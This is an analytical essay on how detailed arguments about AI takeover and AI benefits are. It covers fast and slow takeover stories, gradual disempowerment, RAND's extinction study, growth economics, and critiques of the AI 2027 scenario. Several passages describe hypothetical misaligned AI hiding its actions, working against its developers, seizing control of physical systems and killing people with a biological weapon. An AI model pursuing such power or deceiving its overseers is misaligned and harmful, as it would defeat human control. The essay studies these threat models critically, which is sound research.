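Some researchers who worry about takeover have other reasons for writing few concrete stories. Any such story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and a reader with the right background will notice. This discourages writers, especially if they expect critics to use the mistake against the whole argument. The stories also take a long time to write, and it isn't always clear how they will be used. Some of the people most interested in the future also expect AI to improve so fast that there would be little to narrate.

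Readers sometimes think that refuting one example of how an AI could take over refutes the general claim about takeover. Suppose someone suggests that an AI could kill people with microscopic machines, and a critic explains why such machines are implausible. The defender can fairly reply that the critic has missed the point if the machines were only one route among many. But a defender who gives that reply every time an example is refuted leaves critics nothing to test. People usually offer their most convincing examples first, so if several fail for the same reason, such as requiring a factory that nobody would build, that counts against the general claim too.

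A feasible plan for killing millions of people is also dangerous to publish online, because criminals could read it and developers could train future AI on it. Some people give this as their reason for not saying how a takeover would happen.

When an author keeps a takeover plan secret, outsiders can't tell whether the author has a workable plan or merely believes that one exists. Trusted reviewers could examine the plan privately and publish their verdict. Authors can also state what a plan would require without explaining how to carry it out, for example that an AI would need to control a certain type of factory for a year.

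The literature often leaves out information that would be safe to publish. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that nobody can prove or disprove the futures in this literature, only judge how plausible they are. Almost none of the papers discussed the material, institutional or economic conditions that an uncontrollable AI would depend on, such as chips, server farms and investment, though an author could discuss all of these without helping a terrorist. But the review may make the debate look vaguer than it is, because its search dates from September 2024 and excluded the blogs and books where much of the argument takes place.

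A broader search found more causal detail. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. It counted passages as scenarios only if they narrated the events leading to an outcome in detail, or gave a highly detailed logical argument for how AI could cause it. Forty scenarios about loss of control qualified, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost. Four of those 12 ended in human extinction.

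These figures don't support the complaint that nobody says how people might lose control. By this test, authors were more often vague about the eventual damage than about how control would be lost. But Stix and colleagues found that most scenarios combined several mechanisms, often with one setting off another, and that the researchers couldn't separate these consistently. A passage could therefore contain plenty of causal detail and still make it hard to tell which steps the outcome depended on.

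### Fast and slow takeovers

Published takeover stories rely on very different mechanisms. In the "brain in a box" story, a single AI improves so quickly that nobody has time to respond once it escapes. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written slower stories. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, people gradually delegate control of the economy to AI systems that pursue measurable targets instead of what people want. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, AI systems cause small disasters, people patch each fault, and the systems eventually seize control by force. Andrew Critch's *Production Web* describes automated companies that trade with one another until they have used up resources humans need to survive. The table compares the stories' assumptions.

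| Story | Pressure to keep using AI | What the AI must be able to do | Effect of short-term fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Matters little after release | Gain a decisive advantage from almost nothing | None, for lack of time |
| *What failure looks like*, part one | Strong, with few visible disasters | Nothing dramatic, because people hand over control | They prevent a violent takeover but not the loss of control |
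| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Fairly strong, despite small disasters | Seize control by force, starting with machinery it already runs | They work for a while |
| *Production Web* | Very strong, despite obvious danger | Protect an economy that people depend on | They work for a while |

The fast story requires an AI to go from almost nothing to a decisive advantage before anyone reacts, which is a large technical assumption. The slow stories require less of the AI because people have already given it factories, money and authority. But a slow story needs an explanation of why companies and governments would keep using dangerous systems for years. The better people's decisions and the weaker the commercial pressure, the more capable the AI has to be to win.

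Stories of slow takeover also need short-term fixes to work only partly. People would keep control if the fixes always worked, but if they never did, accidents might become so frequent and alarming that people stopped using the technology. A slow story therefore needs a reason why fixes would work until AI was too entrenched to remove. One possible reason is that developers train AI to produce results that look good to human judges, which would remove visible faults and leave hidden ones.

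Showing that no AI could invent and build new weapons within a few months would seriously weaken the brain-in-a-box story, but it would have little bearing on *What failure looks like*, in which AI never has to defeat anyone.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how humanity could lose control even if no AI deliberately sought power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought, so they can't neglect people entirely.

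In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A state that raised most of its taxes from AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that gained from replacing people could spend some of their growing wealth on influencing politics and culture, which would make the change harder to resist.

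The paper names actors and incentives for each of these changes. Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Developers can copy an AI, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human staff but not for AI. People who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, so employers come to depend on AI sooner.

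Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000, and that workers received 60 of the original 100. If labour's share drops to 12 per cent, workers receive 120 units, twice as much as before, but the economy depends much less on their spending. If the share drops to 3 per cent, they receive 30 units, half as much as before. Investments or government payments could make up the difference. But AI companies might also bid up the price of land and energy, so even an unchanged income would buy less.

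Dubber and Lazar include gradual disempowerment among the accounts that show only that a catastrophe is conceivable. That seems too harsh on the argument's economic steps, which explain who would act and why. The later steps have less support. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives less reason to believe that every government would fail to redistribute income than to believe that firms would want to replace their staff.

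The account can also guide action. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the economic part into a flowchart, in which capable AI leads to widespread use, then job losses, and finally people who can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in this chain, through managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. A government could start preparing these protections without knowing which company or year would matter most.

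In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each change reinforces the next. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts leave out most political conflict and feedback that would slow the process. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. In an example from the sociologist Robert Merton, customers who believe their bank is about to fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if its finances were sound. People who expect AI to make them powerless might likewise organise against it long before it could do so. Jedlička doesn't find this especially reassuring, since the conflict over AI's expected arrival might itself cause some of the worst disruption.

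Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that the companies' economic power would weaken political and cultural resistance. It therefore matters when people resist. Workers can strike effectively while employers need them, but they lose that leverage as AI replaces them. The argument needs evidence that people are likely to act too late, such as how quickly unions and voters responded to earlier kinds of automation. That history might not settle the question, because earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people other work to do.

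### RAND tries to rule out extinction

A team at RAND began with the sceptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, assumed that an AI wanted to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change, and didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived.

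They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. They found extinction by disease harder to rule out. An infection that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. But the team thought an AI might be able to design and spread something even deadlier, if it could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. Deliberately releasing greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide might make the whole planet uninhabitable, though ordinary climate change would not.

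The hypothesis therefore failed for two of the three threats, although Vermeer stresses that either route would be immensely difficult. The team investigated how AI could cause extinction. It doubted that numerical forecasts of extinction were much use to policymakers, and didn't attempt one. The study also showed that researchers can publish the main constraints on a catastrophe without publishing instructions for causing it.

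The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it acquired the aim of causing extinction, gained control of the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help while it hid its actions for long enough, and kept operating after society collapsed.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory replies that an advanced AI need not limit itself to the three threats RAND chose. It adds that an AI could take control without killing most people, then take its time causing extinction. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered.

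Taking control differs from causing extinction because an AI that ruled over people could have them run its power stations, so it wouldn't immediately need to survive without them. RAND's result on extinction is therefore weak evidence of how hard a takeover would be. But the Rotterdam example doesn't show that a takeover would be easy, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already invading and could bomb more cities. An AI would need some comparable means of coercion, and the Observatory mentions hacking, propaganda and hired helpers without explaining how they would provide one. A commenter on the article said it would have benefited from a concrete example.

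### The steps that need support

Critics and defenders give very different odds of AI takeover, but they largely agree on what an argument for it has to explain, including how AI would turn capability into power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this step, and RAND's team listed control of physical systems among its requirements. Yudkowsky and Soares address it when they ask how an AI inside a computer could threaten anyone. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would push people into handing over power.

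An argument for AI takeover also needs a reason why human resistance would fail. The AI in RAND's scenarios would have to stay hidden for long enough, and an AI in a fast takeover would have to move faster than any human response. For a slow takeover, there has to be a reason why warnings and protests would not be enough. A takeover must also last, so there has to be a reason why people couldn't recover control later. AI wanting power is central to Carlsmith's premises and to RAND's scenarios, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require it.

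An argument that leaves out how AI would gain power, or why people would fail to stop it, is incomplete, and the chess analogy doesn't supply what is missing. The weapon, the date and the name of the company usually don't affect the argument, and an author can leave them out for safety or because nobody knows them. Stix and colleagues show that a partial account can still be useful. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. To make this less likely, they recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires, which a company can do without knowing what would go wrong first.

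## Must an argument for large AI benefits say how they would arrive?

Company leaders make some of the largest claims about AI's benefits, often in few words. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published several short essays on the subject in 2025, including "The Gentle Singularity". The table sorts some of his claims by the levels of detail in the drug-approval example.

| Essay | Claim | Level of detail | Missing steps |
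|---|---|---|---|
| "Three Observations" | People can now imagine a world in which they cure all diseases. | Outcome with a named cause | Everything between AI and a cure |
| "Abundant Intelligence" | With 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer. | Outcome with a named cause, plus a number | How an answer on a computer becomes a treatment |
| "The Gentle Singularity" | AI that produces new insights will probably arrive in 2026, and robots that do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027. | Bare outcomes with dates | How developers will get there |
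| "The Gentle Singularity" | People build the first million humanoid robots, which then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chip plants and data centres. | Sketch with gaps unmarked | Who pays, and how robots learn so many trades |
| "The Gentle Singularity" | Whole classes of jobs disappear, but the world gets rich enough to consider new policies. | Sketch with gaps unmarked | Which policies, and who would adopt them |

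The robot claim comes closest to describing a full pathway, because a reader can picture and question each activity in it. The dates and gigawatt figures make other claims easier to check, but they don't explain how those claims would come true.

Altman also writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. That outcome depends on governance, but he gives it only three words in brackets. He suggests first solving the problem of making AI do what people want, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. The word "solve" stands in for steps he doesn't specify. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Altman for the essay but accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't.

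### The compressed 21st century

Few hopeful accounts of AI, apart from *AI 2040: Plan A*, give as much causal detail as Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He supposes that developers have built "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It can control laboratory equipment through a computer, and it runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026, and the essay covers the five to ten years after it does. He predicts biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in that time, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

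Amodei rejects both the idea that such AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He explains why using what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much extra intelligence would help with a given task. He borrows the concept from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots hardly helps once it has run out of planes.

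He lists five things that limit those returns. Some processes in the outside world, such as the growth of cells and animals, go no faster however intelligent the scientist is. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a huge increase in computing power barely improves predictions. People impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. The fifth limit is the laws of physics, which cannot be broken.

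Some of these limits loosen with time. For example, AI might develop laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, or help improve the clinical trial system. Amodei therefore thinks the main uncertainty is how fast things happen and in what order. Even readers who reject his predictions can use the list to ask specific questions about each step.

### From the laboratory to the patient

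One of Amodei's predictions is that AI-assisted medicine could eliminate most cancer. The table follows that claim from the AI to the patient.

| Step | Amodei's support for it | Argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists. | He sets the question aside. | Assumed, openly |
| AI does everything biologists do, including running experiments. | This is mostly part of his definition. Robots or people do the physical work. | Assumed |
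| Major discoveries come ten times as fast. | A few researchers make many of them, and some could have come decades earlier. | Argued |
| The discoveries lead to very effective treatments. | Some past discoveries did, and cancer death rates are already falling. | Partly argued |
| Testing and approval take about a year. | Very effective drugs are easier to test, and regulators approved Covid vaccines in nine months. | Argued |
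| Patients receive the treatments. | Health systems usually adopt drugs that work. | Argued briefly |

The major discoveries Amodei has in mind are mostly tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If they lacked an idea rather than an experiment, more intelligence could have saved much of that time. This is good evidence that some discoveries come later than they need to. Amodei offers less evidence about how many had to wait for an instrument or a slow experiment.

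He estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year, that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that the rest mostly follows from them. That last assumption matters a great deal. If half of all progress sped up tenfold and the other half didn't speed up at all, ten years would bring 55 years of progress, which is within his range, but five years would bring only about 27.

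The prediction about cancer also requires more than faster progress, because new treatments would have to work better than the past trend implies. Death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. Another 50 years at that pace would cut them by 64 per cent, and a century by 87 per cent. Amodei thinks a cut of 95 per cent or more is possible, which would take about 148 years at the same pace.

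Amodei's case on human trials deserves the most attention, because approval times can't halve without shorter trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. His reasoning is statistically sound, since the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. By the usual standards, a trial needs about 390 patients in each group to detect a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation), but only about 25 to detect one four times as large.

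A small trial can still take a long time, because researchers have to wait for untreated patients to get worse before they can tell whether treated patients do better. The Covid vaccine trials finished quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough unvaccinated volunteers caught it within months. Showing that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease in healthy 60-year-olds might take many years, however well the drug worked, unless regulators accepted an early sign such as a blood marker.

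Amodei recognises this problem with ageing. He says reliable biological markers may be what researchers need most, and concedes in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within ten years without yet knowing it. So a marker is essential for a slow disease, even though it is optional for a fast-moving infection.

He is less confident about economics and politics. He describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries' economies grow by 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, the $2,000 he gives for the region would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so the region would come close only after ten years. This calculation ignores population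 growth, which at 2.5 per cent a year would reduce the ten-year figure to about $9,700.

Amodei sees no strong reason to believe that AI will favour democracy and peace. He mentions a universal basic income as a way for people to support themselves once AI did almost everything more cheaply, but he expects it to be only a small part of the solution and says nobody has yet envisioned a good one. That leaves open the question a reporter put to Musk about people without jobs, but Amodei at least acknowledges that it is unanswered.

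### The growth loop

The argument that AI would make the world much richer depends on a feedback loop. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, finds evidence of this loop in history. World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. One explanation is that new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 per cent a year.

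AI that could replace workers and researchers would restore the loop, with AI systems in place of the extra people. Davidson concludes that explosive growth, meaning more than 30 per cent a year, is plausible by 2100 but far from certain. At 30 per cent the economy doubles in under three years, compared with more than 20 years at 3 per cent.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, show how strong the loop has to be. They write output as

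Y = A × K^β

where A is the level of technology and K is everything people can build more of, which now includes AI workers. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. Ideas get harder to find over time, so doubling research effort eventually raises A by only about 25 per cent. But an economy that doubles both gets 2 × 1.25, or 2.5 times the output. It can then invest more than twice as much as before, and growth accelerates. On these estimates the loop works whenever β is above 0.68.

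The equation assumes that AI can replace people throughout the economy, which is the step sceptics doubt most. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They complain that many objections lack numbers. A critic who says that energy will run out should say when, they argue, because they estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use.

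*GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a computer model of the loop in three parts. Investment buys computing power and the research that makes it cheaper. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Automation raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, simulated growth may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, and passes 30 per cent a year at around 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.

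This model is far more mathematical than Amodei's essay, but it includes fewer actors. A single benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions, so there are no rival firms, regulators or voters. The model also leaves out shortages of training data and doesn't distinguish manual tasks from mental ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* acknowledges that the model needs calibrating with real-world data before it can produce realistic predictions.

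Optimists also disagree about where the gains would come from. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett object that Amodei's argument relies on faster research and that he never clearly argues that using AI throughout the economy would bring rapid growth. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic literature and found that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research alone might not.

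*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives research a larger role. In its simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI takes over all software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. If research drives the gains, clinical trials and laboratory experiments are the steps to examine, whereas the supply of robots and employers' willingness to replace staff matter more if the gains come from broad automation.

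### When one task stays slow

Many growth economists object that the slowest task holds back all the others. In a hypothetical clinic with 100 staff, each patient needs 90 hours of desk work and 10 hours of nursing, so 90 people work at desks and ten are nurses. If AI did all the desk work instantly and for free, but only the ten nurses kept working, the clinic would treat as many patients as before. If the other 90 people retrained as nurses, it would treat ten times as many. Better AI couldn't raise the total further, because each patient would still need ten hours of nursing.

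Most of the economy is more flexible than this, since people can partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, as in the clinic, nothing makes up for a shortage. When σ is below one, every task is still essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in unlimited amounts.

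Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens if AI performs some tasks without limit and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, unlimited software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. With the paper's preferred value of 0.3, the gain is under 1 per cent. At 0.3, even unlimited mental work, which the paper puts at a third of the economy, would add less than 20 per cent.

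Their formula leaves the remaining workers where they are, like the ten nurses. Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar formula but let workers move to the tasks that AI can't do. The table shows how many times larger output becomes under each formula in an economy where AI does 90 per cent of tasks without limit and people do the other 10 per cent.

| Elasticity σ | Workers stay where they are | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
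|---|---|---|
| 0, as in the clinic | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3, used by Jones and Tonetti | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5, an example from Erdil and Besiroglu | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61, the default in *GATE* | 35 | 345 |

Two economists could therefore agree completely about what AI will be able to do and still give estimates of its benefits that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. All these figures are upper limits, because the amount of work AI can do is limited. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

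How long the change takes also matters. A hundredfold increase requires steady growth of about 30 per cent a year if it takes 18 years, but less than 10 per cent if it takes 50.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Real incomes cannot be infinite, so the result mainly shows how much growth depends on the last few tasks that people still do.

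Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that their model spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, although companies would have a strong incentive to focus on the bottlenecks. In the clinic, for example, they would try to build a robot nurse. Coey also points out that the model has no digital workers and no way for AI to speed up AI research in particular, but concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mostly because its author thinks automation will come sooner.

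A sceptic of large AI benefits has to name a task that will stay slow and explain why nobody will find a way around it. An optimist has to explain how displaced workers will move to the slow tasks, or how machines will learn to do them.

### Did anyone specify the benefits of electricity?

Altman can fairly answer that nobody could have said in advance how the benefits of earlier technologies would arrive. He places AI in a line with electricity, the transistor, the computer and the internet. When Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, nobody could have listed the refrigerators, hospital scanners and data centres that would later depend on electricity. A critic who insisted on a pathway to each benefit would have wrongly dismissed electricity.

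This is a stronger argument than comparing AI to a chess champion, because technology does have a long record. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth has been stable at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Someone in 1900 could have predicted continued growth at that rate without naming a single future invention.

But a record of steady growth is poor evidence for a sudden acceleration. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives the example of someone in 1970 being told that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper within half a century. That person might well have expected most workers to become obsolete, yet growth stayed at around 2 per cent. Jones argues that this is because people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing, however fast computers do them.

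Earlier technologies also needed changes beyond the inventions themselves. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories took about four decades after the first power stations to get half their mechanical power from electricity. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

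AI may spread faster than earlier technologies did, since most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs, and AI itself can help people reorganise their work. But it can't make hospitals or courts trust it, or make legislatures change the law. The history of technology therefore supports the claim that AI will eventually bring large benefits, even without a detailed account of how. An author who adds "within ten years" also has to explain why these delays would be shorter than in the past.

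### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

Amodei's five limits imply that AI should make the fastest progress in subjects that need no experiments, new data or permission. Mathematics is the clearest case, and it advanced extremely fast in 2026. AI systems proved long-standing conjectures, and some of the proofs were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so checking them required no experiments or regulatory approval.

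Altman's prediction that AI would produce new insights in 2026 has also come true, but he gave almost no mechanism for it, so readers in 2025 had little in his essay to help them judge whether it would.

Medicine moves much more slowly. In September of the same year, rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, entered a Phase 3 trial, usually the last and largest stage of testing before approval. Even if all goes well, approval will probably take another three to four years. A computer can't quickly certify the drug, because researchers have to watch what happens to patients' lungs.

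Amodei's framework predicts this contrast, which therefore supports his account of the limits. The contrast also fits the bottleneck objection. Mathematical research is an even smaller part of the economy than software, so by Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited proofs would add almost nothing to output until someone used them for something else.

Neither case confirms Amodei's timetable for medicine. If we generously assume that powerful AI arrived at the end of 2026, his predictions should come true between 2031 and 2036. If AI then found a promising drug immediately, but animal tests, human trials and review took eight years, as in the drug-approval example, patients would receive it around the end of 2034. That leaves time for only one generation of drugs, while his argument allows for "a few tries", each taking about a year.

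Rentosertib is not a decisive test of that argument either, because its developers found it with much weaker AI and Amodei expects short trials only for drugs that work extremely well. A better test would be a drug from the newest systems that has a large and obvious effect on a slowly progressing disease. If Amodei is right, regulators should be able to approve such a drug about a year after the first patient takes it.

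## How has AI 2027, a scenario written month by month, held up?

Few takeover stories contain as much causal detail as *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", so they tried to be concrete and quantitative, even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures.

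The AI 2027 team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, whereas planners who use intuitive logics choose the ending first. After finishing a catastrophic "race" ending, they added a more hopeful "slowdown" ending based on roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

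Co-author Eli Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. On the most important points they chose what they thought most likely, but they also had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. For example, they thought the specific goals they gave the AI had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right.

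Five research supplements cover computing power, security, AI goals, the date when AI automates coding, and the speed of progress after that. Lifland said the computing forecast went straight into the story. The two forecasts about timing came later and mostly explained the authors' reasoning, because moving the story to 2028 would have required a lot of rewriting. The date mostly did not come from a model, though a reader who sees the graphs beside the story could easily think it did.

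### From AI research to loss of control

The table gives the main steps of the race ending, as Lifland summarised them, with details that could change without affecting the outcome.

| Date in the story | Step | Details that could change |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as people alone would. | The exact figure |
| Early 2027 | AI automates nearly all coding. China steals the leading company's model, which tightens the race. | The theft, if the race is close anyway |
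| Rest of 2027 | Better AI does better research, which produces better AI. Superintelligence arrives within about a year. | The names and designs of the models |
| Late 2027 | Staff find signs that the AI is working against them. A committee of officials and company leaders votes to continue. | The committee and a leaked memo |
| 2028 to 2030 | The AI builds successors that share its goals. It spreads through companies and government, and robots build more robots. | A deal between America and China |
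| 2030 | The AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. | The weapon |

Lifland calls the last step "overdetermined". He thinks that once people have let AI systems with the wrong goals run everything, the systems would have many ways to get rid of humans. In the slowdown ending, the company pauses for a few months and switches to a safer design, which happens to work. The team included this ending partly to show what success might involve, and partly because a single ending would have made them look more confident of catastrophe than they were.

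### Criticisms and replies

Marcus objected that AI 2027 gives readers one frightening story with no odds on the alternatives. He thought this invites the mistake people make in the Linda problem, where they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. He then supposed that the story needs eight independent developments, each with a 5 per cent chance, and multiplied them to get about 4 in 100 billion.

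Marcus's result depends almost entirely on the probability he chose for each step. If each step had a 50 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the product would be 0.4 per cent, and at 80 per cent it would be 17 per cent. The steps are also probably not independent, but Marcus is right that the story doesn't list alternatives with their probabilities. The supplement on coding gives a range of dates, and he points out that only one of its three forecasts gave superhuman coding by 2027 at least a 50 per cent chance.

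Marcus's objection about mechanism is stronger. The story moves through increasingly capable models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, and he found no account of how each leads to the next. Agent-2, for instance, improves because copies of it produce training data day and night. Marcus replies that developers can generate and check mathematics problems this way, but nobody knows how to generate reliable data about, say, the effect of a 30 per cent tariff on the world economy. A defender can answer that AI only needs to become good at AI research first for the story to work, and that a computer can check much of that research, but this answer doesn't cover the parts that depend on judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run.

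He also thought there was little chance of reliable agents that truly advanced AI research by the end of 2025, and the authors' own later estimates for that year were well below their scenario. But he expected such agents to remain at the demonstration stage for years. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release.

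Other critics examined the model behind the coding forecast. It used METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecasters started from 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. They gave roughly equal weight to two curves. On one, every doubling takes equally long. On the other, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so n doublings take

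4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, this total approaches but never exceeds 45 months. Within four years, AI would therefore be able to do infinitely long tasks, whether the longest tasks it could do at the start took 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The table shows how long AI would take to reach the thresholds that two of the forecasters used for a superhuman coder, ignoring any speed-up from AI's help with research.

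| Length of task required | Equal doublings | Doublings that get shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

On the second curve, requiring tasks 80 times as long adds less than eight months. The date therefore depends heavily on the curve's shape, and the forecasters chose the 10 per cent figure without modelling any uncertainty about it.

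The AI 2027 team accepted some of these criticisms. They admitted that a graph they had shared didn't represent their model properly, dropped one of their arguments for the faster curve and revised the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what length of task would correspond to full automation. They added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue, and all three gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the assumptions for each method.

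*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) criticises the scenario's assumptions about defence rather than its dates. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay much as they are, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer by 2029. He lists defences that already exist in early forms. Cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant tests by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5, which together would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so even measles would barely spread. An AI that expected its attack to partly fail might not attack at all.

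Lifland's word "overdetermined" suggests the reply that the outcome does not depend on the particular weapon. Buterin's defences also require that the leading AI does not already control the police and army, cannot hack everyone's systems and does not control what people read. In the race ending, people have given AI authority throughout government by 2030, and China's AI, which might have helped them defend themselves, is misaligned too. Buterin's argument is therefore stronger against an earlier step that the outcome does depend on, in which every major government hands its security to systems that turn out to be on the same side. He thinks governments could choose to keep control of their security local.

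Max Harms raised a different problem in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He broadly shares the authors' fears and admires the scenario, but calls it "unrealistically smooth". If a writer repeatedly picks the most plausible next step, no war, scandal or sudden law interrupts the story. Lifland made the same point on AXRP with the example of a wild event that has a 3 per cent chance each month. Leaving it out is the best guess for any one month, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 it has a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once. With five such independent events, the chance that at least one happens is over 99 per cent.

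Lifland thinks AI 2027 should probably have included more wild events, though critics would then have attacked each one as unlikely. Harms adds that surprises can delay AI more than they can hasten it. He therefore predicted that the scenario would seem too fast in hindsight.

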